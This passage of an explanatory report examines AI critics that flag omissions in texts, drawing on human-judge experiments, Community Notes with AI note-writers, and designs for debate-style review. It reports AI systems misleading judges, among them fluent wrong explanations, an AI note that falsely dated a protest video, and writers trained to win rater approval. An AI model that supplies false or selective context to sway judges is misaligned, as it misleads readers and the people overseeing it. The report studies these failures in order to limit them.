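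A critic who has to name an omission can always find one, because every text leaves out most of what people know about its subject. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with summaries, most of the extra critiques were claims that the summary left something out. A critic of a forty-page report may even say a fact is missing when it appears in an appendix, though a reader can quickly catch that mistake by searching the text.

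### Three wrong critiques of a fair report

Suppose the Mill Road report is fair. Injuries on the city's other roads hardly changed, and the cameras probably did help. There are still three ways a critic could persuade a judge to condemn the report.

The added fact may be false. The critic says that the council stopped counting minor injuries that year, which would make the comparison invalid. The council didn't stop, but the judge can't refute the critic from the report because it doesn't explain how the council counted injuries.

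The fact the critic supplies may be true but not material. For example, the report doesn't mention that the cameras were out of order for two days in March. A critic can make this omission sound like concealment, although two days in a year would hardly change anyone's conclusion.

The critic may also supply a fact that is true but selective. For example, the critic might say that injuries on nearby Park Street, which has no cameras, also fell by a quarter, but leave out that roadworks closed the street for three months. This omission makes it seem that the cameras made no difference. The critique leaves out context, as it accuses the text of doing, and it works like the selective quotation in the experiments with hidden stories. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would pass the critique too.

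The police records would show that the council hadn't changed its count. Whether a two-day outage matters depends on what a reasonable reader would conclude, which no record can show. Someone has to know about the roadworks to answer the point about Park Street.

### Experiments with short claims and headlines

The closest experiments with people used texts of a sentence or two and AI explanations from GPT-3.5. Si and colleagues divided 80 online workers into five groups, and each person judged 20 claims. The researchers tried two ways to make ChatGPT's wrong explanations less misleading. One group saw explanations for both possible verdicts side by side, and another saw ChatGPT's explanation together with ten passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how often participants were right when ChatGPT's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

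| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people both sides raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. So it improves overall accuracy only if the single explanation is right less than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. Seeing both sides was no better than reading the passages, which amounts to using a search engine. People took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with ChatGPT's explanation.

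The two explanations didn't answer each other, so this was closer to double consultancy than to debate. For example, one explanation repeated the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, and the other put him fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could compare only how convincing they sounded. In about 42% of the written reasons that Si and colleagues analysed, participants said they had chosen the side that looked stronger.

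Context critiques often come with sources, so the last row of the table is relevant to them. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation with the passages did not do significantly better than people who saw the explanation alone. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit. Still, showing people a source next to a fluent argument doesn't seem to have the same effect as showing them the source alone.

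In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested fact-checks on 2,159 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT or by people.

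ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about 13. For the four true headlines it called false, its fact-checks lowered the share of people who believed them by 12.75 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 19). Its expressions of uncertainty about the two false headlines raised belief in them by about nine points. These figures come from very few headlines, so they could be quite different with another set.

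DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no significant effect on this measure, but human fact-checks improved it by 18 points. Almost all of that improvement came from true headlines, which people became about 16 points more likely to believe. So these readers benefited more from good support for true headlines than from further criticism of false ones. But the comparison between human and AI fact-checks isn't quite fair, because the researchers told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but didn't say that people had written the others.

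### Systems that look for omissions

Recent work on omissions has mostly tried to detect them automatically in news. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents OmiGraph, which uses a language model to identify information that an article lacks but other coverage contains, and to suggest why the author left it out, for instance to play down a political motive. In *Latent Causal Void* (2026), the model writes out the missing fact instead. The written fact would be more useful to a human judge, who can look up a fact but can seldom verify a motive.

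*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture. It treats a preview as misleading if readers would interpret the story differently after seeing the full context. The open models it tested often missed what was left out because they failed to compare the preview with the context. The paper therefore trains small models to contrast the two interpretations, explain the difference and make a small correction to the headline.

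All three systems look for real omissions. How a person responds to a false alarm is a separate problem, and *When to Trust Context* (2025) comes closer to it, although its judges were AI models. The judges answered questions after a debate about whether to trust an accompanying passage, which was either correct or altered to mislead. With one model as the judge, accuracy with correct passages rose from 37% after one round of debate to 90% after five, but accuracy with altered passages fell from 24% to 17%. The longer debates mostly made the model more willing to accept the passage, which helped only when the passage was correct.

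### Community Notes

In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, volunteers propose short notes that supply missing context under posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X's help page, a note becomes public only if enough people with different points of view find it helpful.

An algorithm decides when that has happened. It codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and looks for the values that best fit the ratings in

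rating ≈ μ + g + b + v·s

where μ is the average rating, g is how generous the rater usually is, b is the note's helpfulness, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, and Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that in practice they closely match the political left and right. If only raters on the right like a note, the product v·s explains their ratings and b stays low. If both sides like it, b has to be high, and X shows the note. The algorithm also pulls b towards zero when a note has few ratings.

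This protects posts from critiques that persuade only one side, but it can't catch a false note that both sides find plausible. It also leaves many posts without a correction. Fortune (2025) describes a study of the 1.76 million notes that X had released by March 2025, which found that more than 90% never became public.

Contributors who think a post is fair can write a note in its defence. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), a copy of one such note, begins with "NNN", contributors' shorthand for "no note needed", and argues that the post contains nothing misleading. Raters found it helpful. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), a contributor makes the opposite argument, defending a proposed note because readers might mistake an old announcement for a recent one. The contributor points out that the note adds context without disputing anything in the post. At least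 one rater marked this as unhelpful. The two sides in such a dispute can agree on the facts and disagree only about whether the omission matters.

### Wrong notes

There is little systematic evidence on how often notes are wrong. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. This suggests that few notes on that subject contain false facts, but an accurate note can still be immaterial or selective. Miller and his co-authors work on Community Notes themselves.

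A false note can do damage even if raters reject it. In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a No Kings protest in Boston. An AI account proposed a note falsely saying that the video was from 2017. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note never became public, but screenshots of it spread, Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually posted a correction. Contributors also rejected other faulty AI notes, including one that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended".

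AI critics are especially likely to add false facts during breaking news. DiResta explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that an AI system searching early on may find mainly the rumour it is supposed to check. In her example, the system called a vote count anomalous, though it noted that the data might be incomplete. It disputed the rumour only after corrections had appeared in its search results.

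Organised groups can also keep a sound critique from reaching readers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its owner's posts. The note was already public but lost its helpful status within about a day. DW's *Fact check* describes the opposite tactic, in which people open new accounts to get chosen notes published, because the system assumes newcomers are unbiased.

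### AI-written notes

X has let AI accounts propose Community Notes since September 2025, but only people can rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes in the seven months to March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote just over half of the publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, 52% came from a single system, X's own Community Writer.

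The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes became public and raters rejected 2.3%, compared with 8.9% and 4.1% of human notes. Some of this difference may come from the choice of posts, because AI accounts write notes on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write them on any post.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, and politically neutral raters scored them about ten points higher out of 100. But only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap mainly to timing, since their system received a post only after users had flagged it, so its notes collected fewer ratings.

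Raters can also tick reasons for their verdicts. In ratings below "helpful", they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes on the same posts (24.0% and 22.6%, not a significant difference), but they more often said the AI notes weren't needed (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes). R Street Institute also found that this was the most common complaint about AI notes. In one of its examples, a note correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

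These complaints suggest that the AI writers are particularly weak at judging whether a fact matters. But the ticks record raters' opinions, and someone who agrees with a misleading post may also say that it needs no note. AI writers can decline to write a note, but they can't write one arguing that a post is fair, because X's system accepts AI notes only on posts they classify as misleading, according to R Street Institute. About 18% of human notes classify the post as not misleading.

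Miller and colleagues show how much filtering an AI critic may need. From the largest list that supplies it with posts, the Community Writer examined about 117,000 posts in four weeks and drafted notes for 66% of them. Its filters discarded most of the drafts, so it submitted notes on about 9,000 posts, and raters found notes on 946 of these helpful. The system also deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that an AI writer makes few mistakes, and Miller and colleagues count deleted notes together with rejected ones when they compare writers.

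Developers train part of the AI note-writing system on which notes people have found helpful. This gives it some of the same incentive as the advisers in the training studies, who learned whatever convinced the judge. Requiring agreement across viewpoints probably makes the incentive less harmful, but Miller and colleagues report only ratings, views and speed, with no independent check of the notes' accuracy. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed any note. The researchers take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI note, but it also means that raters saw no human note defending the post.

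In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, a feature that lets people answer the AI critic. The AI model Grok drafts a note and revises it after contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, and the biggest improvements followed suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. That finding comes from only 285 revisions, and contributors chose which drafts to challenge.

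Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. If those judgments include arguments that a post needs no note, the process corrects false facts better than it deals with immaterial ones. Collaborative notes became public less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few contributors took part.

### An illustration with 100 texts

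The numbers in this example are invented. A judge reviews 100 texts, of which 20 mislead by omission and 80 are fair. The judge works alone, then with a critic, then with a critic and a rebuttal from someone who defends the text.

| Arrangement | Misleading texts caught (of 20) | Fair texts condemned (of 80) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| With a critic | 16 | 16 | 80 |
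| With a critic and a rebuttal | 15 | 8 | 87 |

With the critic's help, the judge catches 16 of the 20 misleading texts instead of 8, but also wrongly condemns 16 of the 80 fair ones instead of 4. The total number of correct judgments falls from 84 to 80, which the judge could match by passing every text unread. A test that used only the misleading texts would show an improvement from 40% to 80%.

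If the judge catches C misleading texts and condemns F fair ones, the number of right verdicts is

C + (80 − F)

With a critic and a rebuttal, C is 15, so matching the judge's 84 right verdicts without help requires 15 + 80 − F ≥ 84, or F ≤ 11. The rebuttal is still worthwhile with one fewer catch, provided that the judge condemns at most 11 fair texts.

Accuracy counts both errors equally, but an organisation may consider one worse than the other. Suppose that missing a misleading text does k times as much harm as condemning a fair one. The total harm is then 12k + 4 for the judge alone, 4k + 16 with a critic, and 5k + 8 with a critic and a rebuttal. The total is lower with a critic and no rebuttal than for the judge alone if k is above 1.5. Adding the rebuttal gives the lowest total when k is between about 0.6 and 8. A reviewer of drug safety summaries might reasonably put k above 8 and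 prefer the critic without a rebuttal, at least for a first screening.

The result also depends on how many of the texts are misleading. If the judge catches the same share of misleading texts and wrongly condemns the same share of sound ones as before, adding the critic and the rebuttal makes the judge more accurate only when more than one text in eight is misleading. With 10 misleading texts in 100, the judge would assess an average of 89.5 texts correctly alone and 88.5 with both advisers.

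### Designing a review

Several findings suggest ways to limit false rejections when a critic supplies missing context, but they come from other tasks and still need to be tested on omissions in long texts.

The critic should give a source for every added fact and quote the passage that supports it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge became less accurate when advisers could argue without verified quotations. An organisation could have someone confirm each quotation before the judge sees it. X already automates part of this check. Before the Community Writer claims that a post shows old footage, a filter compares screenshots and requires the cited source to contain exactly the same footage. The organisation might also show the judge the source passage before the critic's argument, because Si and colleagues' participants did better with the passages alone (54%) than with the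 passages and a wrong explanation (43%).

A confirmed fact may still be immaterial, so the judge should decide separately whether a claim is true and whether it matters. Raters' complaints about AI notes show that a critic can be accurate but supply facts that don't matter. A fluent critique is also likely to influence judges most when they decide what matters. In the experiment on funding applications, GPT-4's written reasons increased rejections on subjective criteria but not on criteria that evaluators could check.

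One possible procedure uses the comparison from *What's Left Unsaid?*. The judge reads the text and writes down its main conclusion, then reads the added fact in one neutral sentence, without the critic's argument, and writes down the conclusion again. If the conclusion is the same, the omission wasn't material for that judge. The two-day camera outage would probably fail this test, but the injuries on Park Street would pass, because they change the conclusion until the judge learns about the roadworks.

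For that reason, someone should be able to reply on the text's behalf, both to dispute facts and to add them. In the experiments on factual claims, an opponent mainly kept people from abandoning correct answers, and a fair text needs the same protection. The defender should follow the same rules on sources as the critic, since a defender can also invent facts or choose them selectively. The author is an obvious choice but may be less skilled than an AI critic, in which case a second AI model could help. A single reply is a sensible starting point, because *When to Trust Context* found that longer debates made model judges more willing to accept false context.

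An organisation should also vary the order of the critique and the defence, because speaking first may have helped debaters in the detective-story experiment. After reading the text, half of the judges could see the critique first, and the other half could see the defence first. If the two groups often disagree, the order is influencing the verdicts, and another judge could review the disputed texts.

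Any trial of such a system needs fair texts as controls. If DeVerna and colleagues had tested ChatGPT only on false headlines, it would have scored 90% and they would have missed its mistakes about true ones. Judges may also be too suspicious before they see any critique. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of experiments on news judgment, found that people tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news. This bias was more than twice as large when a headline came with a picture and an opening sentence as when it appeared alone.

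Researchers could make paired controls by deleting one material fact from a fair text to produce a misleading version. Experts who haven't seen any critiques would confirm that the full version is fair. The critic would then attack both versions, and each judge would see only one of them. If judges condemned the full version nearly as often as the shortened one, they would be responding to the critic rather than the omission. The researchers would need about 200 independent verdicts on fair texts in each arrangement to have 80% power to distinguish a false rejection rate of 20% from one of 10%, as in the invented example.
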